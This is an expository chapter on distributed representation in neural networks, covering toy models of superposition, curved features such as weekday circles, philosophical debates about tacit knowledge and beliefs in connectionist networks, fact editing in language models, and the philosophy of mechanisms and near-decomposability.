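To see how a network could store more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. The list **x** has one number per feature. A matrix *W* turns it into a shorter list **h** = *W***x**, and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. The same matrix, turned on its side, measures how far **h** points in each of those directions. The network then adds a constant *b*, the bias, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

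output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + *b*)

With five features and two dimensions, the five directions can't all be at right angles to each other. A trained network does best by spreading them evenly, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If each direction has length 1, a feature that is fully on gives a reading of 1 in its own direction, cos 72° = 0.309 in the two neighbouring directions and cos 144° = −0.809 in the two beyond them. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.309 removes the small positive ones.

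| Input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 on, before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Feature 1 on | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 on | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature is recovered correctly except that the bias weakens it, and trained networks lengthen the directions slightly to compensate. Neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are also recovered when they are on together. When features 1 and 3 are on together, their directions are 144 degrees apart and mostly cancel, and what remains points exactly in the direction of feature 2. The output therefore shows feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3. No later layer can correct this, because **h** is the same as if feature 2 alone had been on at a strength of 0.618.

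The arrangement's value depends on how often such pairs occur. Suppose each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then exactly one feature is on for about 20% of inputs, and two or more for about 2%. The network gains three extra features and rarely produces false readings. If each feature is on half the time, two or more are on for 81% of inputs, and the false readings would outweigh the gain. Features that are rarely on are called *sparse*. Hinton and colleagues required the same sparsity for their overlapping zones.

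When features were common, the trained networks accordingly used one dimension for each of the two most important ones and dropped the other three. A University of Cambridge poster on the model reports that as features become sparser, the network first stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and then arranges all five as a pentagon. Without ReLU, storing more than two features never helps, because the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of the extra features.

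Networks can also calculate with features in superposition. Computing the absolute value of one number takes two units, as an earlier example showed, so forty units would ordinarily handle twenty numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with forty units to compute the absolute values of a hundred numbers. When the numbers were sparse enough, the network computed useful approximations for more than forty of them.

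These networks are small and use artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results, which show that superposition can happen but not how common it is. There are good reasons to expect it in language models. A language model represents a great many people, presumably more than it has units, and hardly any of them come up in a given sentence. Many of its units also respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect from superposition.

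### Features that are not single directions

The pentagon is still a *linear* code, because each feature has one direction and the feature's strength is the distance along that direction. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this implies that a feature should have the same direction in every context, and that steering along that direction should strengthen the feature gradually. The direction used to store a feature can differ from the one used to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the two can be almost at right angles, unless both have lengths close to 1.

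An apparent counterexample to linear codes came from a network that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could not detect whether a square held a black or a white piece, although more complicated probes could. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda reports that linear probes succeeded when he used them to detect whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This distinction is more useful to the network because it predicts moves for both sides. The code was linear, but in a feature that the first researchers had not thought of.

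Some features seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. A circle suits sums such as "two days after Saturday" because counting forward works the same way across the end of the week. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for such sums, and that the circles represent time continuously, with the early morning of a day placed nearer the day before.

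In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the second claim and reached a different conclusion. When they moved an activation in equal steps around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much.

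Steering gave the clearest result. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely at right angles to the weekdays. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model arranged a cyclic concept in a circle but didn't use the circle for its calculation, so the first claim may not hold for every model either.

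Other recent work finds curved features elsewhere:

- *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model keeps count in order to break lines of text. The counts lie along a rippling curve that occupies a few dimensions. One dimension would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, and a dimension for each count would be wasteful.
- Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, could decode a map of the night sky from most of the open models of about 100 billion weights that they examined. On objects they had held back from fitting, the better median errors were 12 to 21 degrees. This is a probe result, so it doesn't establish that the models use the map.
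- *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examined one layer of the model Qwen 3.5 and found that the dominant concepts are often roughly linear, with a long tail of more complicated shapes that one-dimensional methods miss.

A curved shape may still consist of simple features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovered such shapes for dates and colours using only how strongly each feature was active, not its direction. Features for neighbouring dates tend to be active together, and this alone can produce a circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* likewise treats separate features and a continuous curve as sometimes equivalent descriptions. A researcher may therefore be able to choose whether to describe a representation as one part with several dimensions or as several parts with one dimension each.

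Elhage and colleagues also describe a nonlinear code. It packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one by rounding the first down and storing the second in the remaining digits. With the first rounded to one decimal place, 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. No direction corresponds to either number. Raising the packed number from 0.399 to 0.400 changes the second number from 0.99 to 0. They doubt that networks use such codes widely. They would treat the packing as another computation to work out, and as a serious obstacle only if a network did complicated calculations without ever unpacking the numbers.

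### Which forms of distribution leave separate parts

A practical test of whether a representation has separate parts is to remove one item and see whether the others change. Compositional representations pass this test easily. In the semi-local code, for example, switching off the unit for red leaves green, blue and every shape unchanged.

The rotated code also passes, but only if the researcher removes a direction rather than a single unit. Suppose an object is red and not square, so the activations are 0.71 and 0.71. Setting the first unit to zero cuts the reading for red from 1 to 0.5 and raises the reading for square from 0 to 0.5. A researcher who only switched off units would conclude that colour and shape were entangled. Removing the direction for red instead cuts the reading for red to 0 and leaves the reading for square at 0. The weekday circle and the time of day seem to be separate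 in this way in a real language model, since a push along one had almost no effect on the other.

In the pentagon, even removing a feature's own direction damages other features. Without the direction for feature 1, only one dimension is left, and features 2 and 3 point the same way along it. A later unit then receives the same input from feature 2 as from a stronger feature 3. The features are still distinct in that each has its own direction and can be on or off independently of the rest. Someone who knows all five directions can usually work out which features are on if few are on at once. Finding such directions in a trained network is difficult, and researchers mostly try to do it with sparse autoencoders.

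A code can store several items recoverably without a separate place for each one. Kanerva (1997), in *Fully Distributed Representation*, encodes a record with several fields as one long random string of bits, with no part of the string set aside for any one field, and shows how to extract each field from it.

Superposition is therefore the main threat to separate parts, and it is more serious when more features are active together. If features are sparse, it makes the parts hard to identify and causes occasional interference between them. But when features are often active together, different combinations produce the same activations, and then there is no fact about which features the network is representing. Training pushes away from that extreme, at least in the small networks, because mixing up features leads to more errors.

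Researchers have to measure how distributed a given network is. LibreTexts reports that Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem in 2005, worked out what each of its sixteen hidden units did, and then disabled them one at a time. Disabling a unit with a more local role caused a more severe and specific failure. The network had both local and distributed units, although many people would have called it distributed throughout.

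## Knowledge stored in weights without being stated

A language model that nobody is using has weights but no activations, yet it still seems to know the capital of France. Premise A1, that no part of a network is a statement of a rule or a fact, is therefore mainly about weights. Philosophers first argued about unstated knowledge in chess programs and human grammar, and later applied the same ideas to networks.

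### Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge

Psychologists usually call knowledge explicit when a person can report it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) separates the question of whether a person can report knowledge from the question of how a system stores information. The human visual system, for example, represents a great deal that never becomes conscious. A language model can print the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", but this output doesn't show how its weights store the fact.

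A pocket calculator can illustrate three ways a machine holds knowledge. Suppose it contains a table of products up to nine times nine, and circuits that carry digits. The fact that 7 × 8 = 56 is *explicit* because the table contains it. The product of 27 and 48 is *implicit* because the table doesn't contain it, but the machine can work it out from the entries. The rule for carrying digits is *tacit* because it is built into the circuits without being stated anywhere in the machine.

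The line between explicit and implicit is hard to draw. Steiner describes a classical view, which he finds in Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, on which a system represents something explicitly if the form of a distinct physical symbol encodes it. On the procedural view, which he attributes to David Kirsh among others, explicitness depends on what the system must do to use the information. Kirsh measures it by how much computation the system needs to extract the information. By this test, "12" is a more explicit way to write twelve than "the square root of 144", though the difference shrinks for someone who has memorised the squares. Explicitness then comes in degrees and depends on the user. A language model asked for a country's capital produces the name in one pass through its layers, whereas someone with a printout of the weights would have to do billions of multiplications by hand.

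Even on the classical view, some of a machine's rules must be built into the way it works rather than stated. If it needed a stated rule for everything it did, it would also need a stated rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use A1 to separate networks from ordinary computers, because every computer depends on unstated rules, and networks differ only in how much is left unstated.

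Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program can carry information that it doesn't state. He starts with a remark, reported by Daniel Dennett, that a certain chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated that aim. The information might lie in the order of the program's steps. For instance, a program that diagnoses faulty circuits may check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply works, even if its memory contains no record of this. Or the information might lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" lead to a particular house, but nobody could work out its location from them without the streets or a map. Similarly, a chess program might have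 poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit in a way that draws out its queen.

Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. Suppose the chess program contains the instruction to deploy the queen early. The program acts on this instruction but cannot use it as a premise in reasoning or weigh evidence against it, so Cummins denies that the program believes it. The instruction may well be written in a file, but that file is read by the software that runs the chess program, never by the chess program itself. Similarly, the software that runs a neural network reads the network's weights from a file. The weights determine what the network does with its inputs, but the network has no access to them as information about itself.

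Cummins holds that a rule a system merely executes is not, strictly speaking, knowledge. Such a rule is still usually called "tacit knowledge", a term that need not imply belief. But the term needs a stricter condition than behaviour that fits a rule, because a rubber band's behaviour fits the rule "if pulled, stretch", and few people would credit it with even tacit knowledge.

### Two theories of one small language

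The philosopher Martin Davies proposed such a condition in a 1989 paper, *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge*. It is easiest to explain with a toy language that Gareth Evans had devised. The language has ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences.

One theory of this language has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, such as "'Fa' means that John is bald". Another has 20 axioms about words, such as "'a' refers to John" and "a name followed by 'F' means that the person it refers to is bald". Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so someone who understands all 100 sentences conforms to both. Davies asked what would make it true that this person tacitly knows the second theory and not just the first.

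Davies answers that the causes inside the speaker must have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. The axiom for "a" helps to derive the meanings of ten sentences. A speaker tacitly knows that axiom only if a single internal state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of all ten. Davies calls such a state a *causal common factor*. The word theory requires 20 of these states. Each helps to cause the understanding of ten sentences, and understanding any one sentence involves two of them. The list theory requires only that the understanding of each of the 100 sentences has its own cause. None of these states has to express an axiom in any inner language, which is why the knowledge can be tacit.

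The two structures lead to different predictions once something changes:

| Event | If the speaker has the list | If the speaker has the word theory |
|---|---|---|
| Damage destroys one state | One sentence is lost | Ten sentences are lost together |
| "a" comes to refer to Mary | Ten separate changes | One change |
| The speaker learns a new name from one sentence | Understands that sentence | Understands nine further sentences too |

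The rubber band fails Davies's condition for any theory of this kind because it has no separate states that combine in different ways. The condition does not require symbols, so a network could in principle meet it.

Davies concluded that descriptions of networks as having tacit knowledge are only approximately true. This is because a weight's effect can depend on the rest of the input. Suppose a hidden unit turns negative totals into zero and receives 1 from the name "a", 1 from the predicate "G" and −2 from the predicate "F". For the sentence "Ga", its total is 2, or 1 without the name, so the name makes a difference of 1. For "Fa", the total is −1, or −2 without the name. Both become zero, so the name makes no difference through this unit even though its weight is the same. If a network has many such units, the ten sentences with "a" may have very similar but not identical causes.

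Davies took this to be a serious problem for connectionism as a theory of human thought, if thought requires causes that are strictly the same from case to case. It is less of a problem for the claim that networks have working parts. A heart valve is a working part even though it doesn't close in exactly the same way at every beat. Researchers have to measure how good the approximation is in a particular network.

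### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made a stronger claim in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that in some networks nothing corresponds to an individual stored proposition. They were challenging the everyday view of beliefs, which they said treats beliefs as meaningful states that cause behaviour and are *functionally discrete*, meaning that each can be gained, lost or causally active separately from the others. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

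Causal activity is the more demanding part. In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could conclude from either belief alone that the butler is lying. According to the everyday view, there is a fact about whether Clouseau used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

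Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks that meet three conditions:

- The weights store information in a widely distributed way.
- Individual hidden units have no comfortable interpretation as symbols.
- The network is meant as a model of thinking itself, and not of the brain tissue that carries it out.

They argued that if human memory works like such a network, beliefs do not exist. They did not claim that it does work this way. The last condition matters only for that conclusion about people, so we can drop it when the subject is the network itself.

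As an illustration, they trained Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It has 64 weights into the hidden units, four into the output unit, and five biases. These 73 numbers had to encode the truth values of sixteen propositions, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B on the same propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs".

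In an older kind of model, which represents each proposition with labelled nodes and links, adding the proposition about eggs would mean adding one node and its links. Networks A and B differ in many weights, and Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any part of that difference as the proposition about eggs. Because each weight helps store many propositions and many weights contribute to every answer, Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role.

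The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues published the input codes, and "Fish have eggs" activates two input units that none of the other sixteen propositions uses. Someone could add the new proposition to Network A by adjusting only the four weights that lead from one of these units to the hidden units. The right values would give the hidden units the same activations as "Fish have fins", which the network already classifies as true. The other sixteen answers would not change, because an input unit that is off contributes nothing, whatever its weights are. The widespread differences between the networks result from how they were trained, and don't show that adding the proposition required widespread changes.

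A fact added in this way would have weights of its own, so it would not be an example of distributed storage. But the input codes also allow a distributed solution that is much simpler than sixteen stored facts. Fur, paws, legs and fleas each turn on four or six of the eight predicate units. Scales, fins and gills turn on two, and eggs turn on three. For dogs and cats, the true propositions are those with at least four predicate units on. For fish, they are those with at most three. Two of the subject units are on only for fish. A network with just two hidden on-off units can therefore get all seventeen propositions right:

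| Hidden unit | Weight from each predicate unit | Weight from each fish unit | Turns on when its total is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal unit | 1 | −5 | 3.5 |
| Fish unit | −1 | 5 | 6.5 |

The output is "true" if either hidden unit is on. For "Dogs have fur", the mammal unit's total is 4, so it turns on. For "Fish have legs", the totals are 4 − 10 = −6 and −4 + 10 = 6, so both units stay off and the answer is "false". This network also gives the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A got both right too, although it hadn't been trained on them either.

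Network A may have learned a different solution. But the two-unit network shows a gap in using Ramsey and colleagues' argument to support Argument A. No proposition has its own part in that network, and nobody could remove "Dogs have fur" by taking out a part. Yet the network has two identifiable working parts, each with a clear function. Even if their argument succeeds, it rules out only parts that correspond to single propositions, and a network can have parts of other kinds.

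### Replies to the argument

Ramsey and colleagues considered several replies to their argument. One identifies a belief with the pattern of activation that appears when the network receives the proposition. They answered that beliefs last longer than activations. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about something else. Another reply identifies the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They objected that such dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle. A third reply is that the network may have a discrete code that nobody has noticed, just as a word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still delete it cleanly. They conceded that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that this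 was likely. Few methods for looking for such a code existed in 1990.

The argument seems to depend on the principle that if the units and connections that encode one item are active, then every item they encode is active too. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked this principle by offering a concrete network as a counterexample. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

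Egan's own objection is that the step from "no separate part represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role" is valid only if a representation must have a separate part in order to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this. Egan compares the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single item with a distinct effect, although the complex chemical structure that realises it may have no special significance in biochemistry. Something can be one unit in one science and an arbitrary collection in a more detailed one. The comparison shows that the inference is invalid in general, but not that any particular network contains something like a gene. Showing that requires finding states that can be changed one at a time.

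She also points out that beliefs are less separate than the everyday examples suggest. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. A realistic standard would allow a belief to change along with closely related ones.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for causal activity that doesn't require separate parts. A belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, illustrates this with someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. They wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but their belief that cats have fur made no difference. Stich objects that the test fails when there is a backup. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train but would otherwise have thought of the hotel, he would have reached the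 same conclusion either way, so the test wrongly counts his belief about the train as inactive. The objection is sound, but it applies to any system with a spare cause, including one with separate parts. Finding out which belief Clouseau used would require following what happened inside him on that occasion.

In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues more broadly that a description of someone's beliefs is about the abilities of the whole person. It places the person in a web of possible actions and responses, whose inner causes can be scattered and varied. If that is right, discoveries about storage can't refute everyday talk of beliefs, but such talk doesn't reveal how the system works either. A language model's answers can justify saying that it knows the capital of France, but they leave open what its parts are. Stich himself later doubted that errors in everyday psychology could show that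 beliefs don't exist. His doubts concerned how words like "belief" refer to things, so they don't affect the point about distributed storage.

### Two facts in two weights

A unit with two weights shows how a stored item can be changed separately without having a separate place. Suppose the unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, and its weights are 4/√2 and 2/√2. It then stores two "facts": it returns (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for the input (1, 1)/√2, and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 for the input (1, −1)/√2.

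Now suppose the answer to (1, −1)/√2 should be 2. For an input of length 1, like these, a simple correction is

new weights = old weights + (wanted answer − present answer) × input

which gives (4, 2)/√2 + 1 × (1, −1)/√2 = (5, 1)/√2. Both weights have changed. The edited unit returns (5 − 1)/2 = 2 for the corrected input, and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for the other one, as before.

| Weights | Answer to (1, 1)/√2 | Answer to (1, −1)/√2 | Answer to (1, 0) |
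|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (4, 2)/√2 | 3 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Edited: (5, 1)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 3.54 |
| First weight set to zero: (0, 2)/√2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Removing a single weight damages both facts, so neither weight stores only one of them. The edit still changed one fact without affecting the other because the two inputs are at right angles, so changing the weights along one input has no effect on the answer to the other. Someone who compared the original and edited weights, as Ramsey and colleagues compared their two networks, would see that every weight had changed and might mistakenly conclude that the facts were inseparable.

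Each fact can also be active without the other. The original weights are the sum of two components, 3 × (1, 1)/√2 and 1 × (1, −1)/√2. When the input is (1, 1)/√2, the first component contributes 3 and the second contributes 0. It therefore makes sense to ask which stored fact produced the answer, even though the calculation used both weights.

A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could object that the storage in this example is local, because each fact has its own direction in the space of weights. Only the pattern over individual weights is distributed, and that pattern is not discrete. This is a fair description, and it parallels the rotated code for red and square, which also looked mixed only because of the choice of axes. But anyone who accepts it also accepts the point that matters for Argument A, which is that weights can have separate parts that nobody would see by inspecting the weights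 one at a time.

The example also shows that only a limited number of answers can be changed independently. For the input (1, 0), the original unit returns 2.83 and the edited one returns 3.54. If the original answer was also a fact worth keeping, the edit has damaged it. No other edit could have avoided this, because the unit has only two weights, and preserving its answers to two inputs in different directions fixes both of them. In general, a unit with *n* weights can have at most *n* answers that can each be changed without affecting the rest. If it stores more facts than that, some of them depend on one another, and editing one of those will change others.

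### Editing facts in language models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried the same kind of edit on language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which spoiled the prediction, and then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time to see which restorations brought back the prediction.

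Over about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, about a third of the way through the model, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

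They then edited one feed-forward matrix so that, for instance, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Like the correction in the two-weight example, the edit acts mainly on the input pattern for the chosen subject. It uses statistics about typical inputs to limit the effect on other patterns. They also tested the model on similar subjects whose answers should not have changed. The model ranked the right answer above the newly inserted one in 78.1% of these cases before editing and 75.4% after it. By this measure, a single fact can be changed with little effect on facts about similar subjects.

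*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relation between how strong an effect tracing shows in a layer and how well edits to that layer work. If tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where it shows a strong effect. Instead, edits often succeeded in layers that had seemed unimportant for the fact, and the tracing results added hardly anything to predictions of editing success based on the choice of layer alone.

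This is less surprising because all the layers add to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. A successful edit shows that a researcher can override an answer at that point, but the original fact may be somewhere else or in several places. The tracing results may still be correct about where information flows while the model answers, but neither experiment identifies a part that is itself the fact.

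Edits also tend to be too narrow. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also answer that visitors to the tower need to travel to Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that existing methods often failed to produce them. By Egan's standard, a belief changes together with closely related beliefs, so these edits change the model's answer more than its belief.

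*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each edit to directions in which it has almost no effect on the outputs for a large sample of inputs that should stay the same. The change from (4, 2)/√2 to (5, 1)/√2 in the two-weight example is exactly this type of edit, so the resemblance is much closer than in earlier work. The restriction improved most of the editing methods tested by more than a third on average. This is good evidence that part of the earlier damage came from careless edits, and that the weights have some room for separate changes.

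In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests of model editing had often fed the model the correct answer piece by piece while checking whether it could produce that answer. Without this help, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. When they made edits to the same model one after another, the methods they tested failed drastically by 1,000 edits.

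The two-weight example would lead us to expect some interference. The matrix that Meng and colleagues edited in GPT-2 XL receives 6,400 numbers at a time, so editing it can separately change the outputs for at most 6,400 input patterns, and a language model stores far more than a few thousand facts. But a thousand edits is well below that limit, so the failures probably also reflect edits that are larger or less precise than they need to be. An editing method has to choose a direction in which to change the weights, and a poorly chosen direction will disturb other facts even if a better one exists. Parameter decomposition tries to find better directions by splitting the weights into components before anyone edits them.

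## Mechanisms as organised parts

A network's weight matrix can be split into the sum of two other matrices in infinitely many ways, and most of these splits explain nothing about how the network works. A component must therefore meet further conditions to count as a working part. Philosophers of science have been trying to specify these conditions since the 1990s, mostly by studying how biologists explain processes such as protein synthesis. They call their approach the new mechanism, to distinguish it from that of Descartes and Boyle, and they accept any kind of cause, including ones that involve no pushing or pulling.

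### Four definitions

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The changes run from a set-up condition to a termination condition. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), describes an image classifier in these terms. At set-up, the network has its weights and receives a picture. The entities are its units, connections and layers, and the activities include weighting, adding and setting negative totals to zero. The process terminates when the last layer produces a probability for each label. The changes are regular because the same picture always produces the same probabilities.

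In 2002, James Woodward set a stricter condition for models of mechanisms. An acceptable model must describe organised parts and give a rule for each part's behaviour that still holds when someone intervenes on the part. The model must also show how the output would change if the inputs or parts changed. Finally, it must be possible to change each part's rule without changing the others. For example, a mechanic can fit new brakes to a car without altering how the engine responds to the accelerator. A network's units are independent in this way, since changing the weights into one unit does not change how the other units combine their inputs. It is less clear whether larger parts are independent. If two abilities share the same weights, changing one may well affect the other, as happened when researchers edited facts in networks.

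William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. A network as a whole has a function because its developers want it to classify pictures or continue text. They don't assign a function to any particular hidden unit, but one could argue that hidden units acquire functions through training, which keeps weights that reduce the error, much as hearts acquired the function of pumping through natural selection.

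Stuart Glennan and others later proposed a minimal definition to capture what these accounts have in common. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. The definition doesn't require regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. It doesn't require a function either, so hurricanes can count as mechanisms. A mechanism's parts may be only partly independent of one another. The structural sense of "mechanical" is based on this definition.

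| Definition | What it asks of parts | Regularity? | Function? | Separate changes? | Do a network's units meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machamer, Darden and Craver | They engage in activities | Yes | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Woodward | Each follows a stable rule | Only in each part's rule | No | Yes | Mostly, but nobody can see from millions of units how the output would change |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen | They carry out operations | Not mentioned | Yes | No | Yes, if the function belongs to the whole network |
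| Minimal | They act and interact | No | No | No | Yes |

### Mechanisms of particular phenomena

A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and its boundaries depend on which phenomenon we want to explain. For example, the horn is part of the mechanism by which a car warns pedestrians, but not part of the mechanism by which the car moves.

Rabiza's account of the image classifier lists backpropagation and the reduction of error among the network's activities. These belong to the mechanism by which the network learns, which includes the training program and thousands of labelled pictures. They are not part of the mechanism by which the finished network classifies a picture, because its weights no longer change.

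We therefore have to ask whether a network has identifiable working parts for a particular task. A model might have a few clearly separate parts for adding numbers and nothing comparable for telling jokes. The same units may also belong to several mechanisms at once, just as a car's battery serves both the horn and the headlights.

### Organisation and near-decomposability

Organised parts do something together that depends on how they are arranged. Hochstein gives the example of signalling between nerve cells, which would stop if the ion channels and neurotransmitters swapped places. By contrast, the weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains, and rearranging the grains does not change it. The new mechanists call such properties aggregates. The molecules of a flowing liquid can also change places without affecting the flow, so it is less obvious that the liquid is a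 mechanism.

A network is organised in this sense. Reordering the units in a layer does not change the output if each unit keeps its connections, but moving the weights to different connections can change it. The three-input unit described earlier received 1, 0.5 and 0.2 through the weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 0.6. If the first two weights are swapped, the total becomes −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1 and the unit's activation falls to zero, although the weights are the same three numbers.

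A system can be organised without having parts that we can study one at a time. In the 1960s, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *near-decomposability* to describe systems that do have such parts. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are stronger than interactions between parts. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) quotes his two conditions. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in aggregate.

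Two flats with a thick wall between them meet both conditions. Over a few minutes, the temperature of a room depends on the other rooms in the same flat and hardly at all on the neighbouring flat. Over a day, some heat comes through the wall, but the amount depends on how warm the neighbouring flat is overall, not on which of its rooms has the heater. We can therefore explain the temperatures in each flat separately, treating the other flat as if it had a single temperature.

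Simon used a story about two watchmakers, both often interrupted by the telephone, to explain why such systems are common. One builds stable subassemblies and then joins them, so an interruption ruins only the piece in hand. The other builds each watch in one go and loses all the work on an unfinished watch whenever the telephone rings. If a watch has 1,000 parts and the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the chance of completing a ten-part subassembly is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, while the chance of completing the whole watch in one go is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Simon thought that evolved structures are likely to be nearly decomposable for similar reasons.

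*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) presents this theory as a reason to be confident that people can understand complex things. That reason doesn't directly apply to neural networks. Gradient descent starts with a complete network and adjusts all its weights together, so nothing in training corresponds to an interrupted assembly. If trained networks are nearly decomposable, there must be another reason, such as separate regularities in what they learn.

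Near-decomposability also depends on how we divide the system. Take the rotated code for red and square, in which each feature is a direction across two units. Suppose the weights to the next layer triple the strength of red and pass on square unchanged. Written out for individual units, these weights are:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To new unit 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To new unit 2 | 1 | 2 |

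Each unit strongly affects both units in the next layer, so the units are not nearly decomposable. But the directions for red and square don't interact. Red, (0.71, 0.71), becomes (2.13, 2.13), which is still purely red, and square, (−0.71, 0.71), doesn't change.

### Decomposition and localisation

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Robert Richardson described a strategy scientists use to find mechanisms. Kästner and Crook apply it to neural networks in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, because they think researchers should study these networks as biologists study organisms. *Decomposition* breaks a phenomenon down into simpler tasks that together would produce it. *Localisation* assigns each task to a part of the system. *Recomposition* then puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the phenomenon.

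Their main example is the detection of curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. A team that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata first generated, for each unit in the early layers, a picture that activated it as strongly as possible, and used these pictures to sort the units into families, such as units for lines or for curves. They then traced the connections backwards from the curve units. Units that respond to small striped patches feed units that respond to rudimentary lines. These feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve units. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 weights and other parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe how it works.

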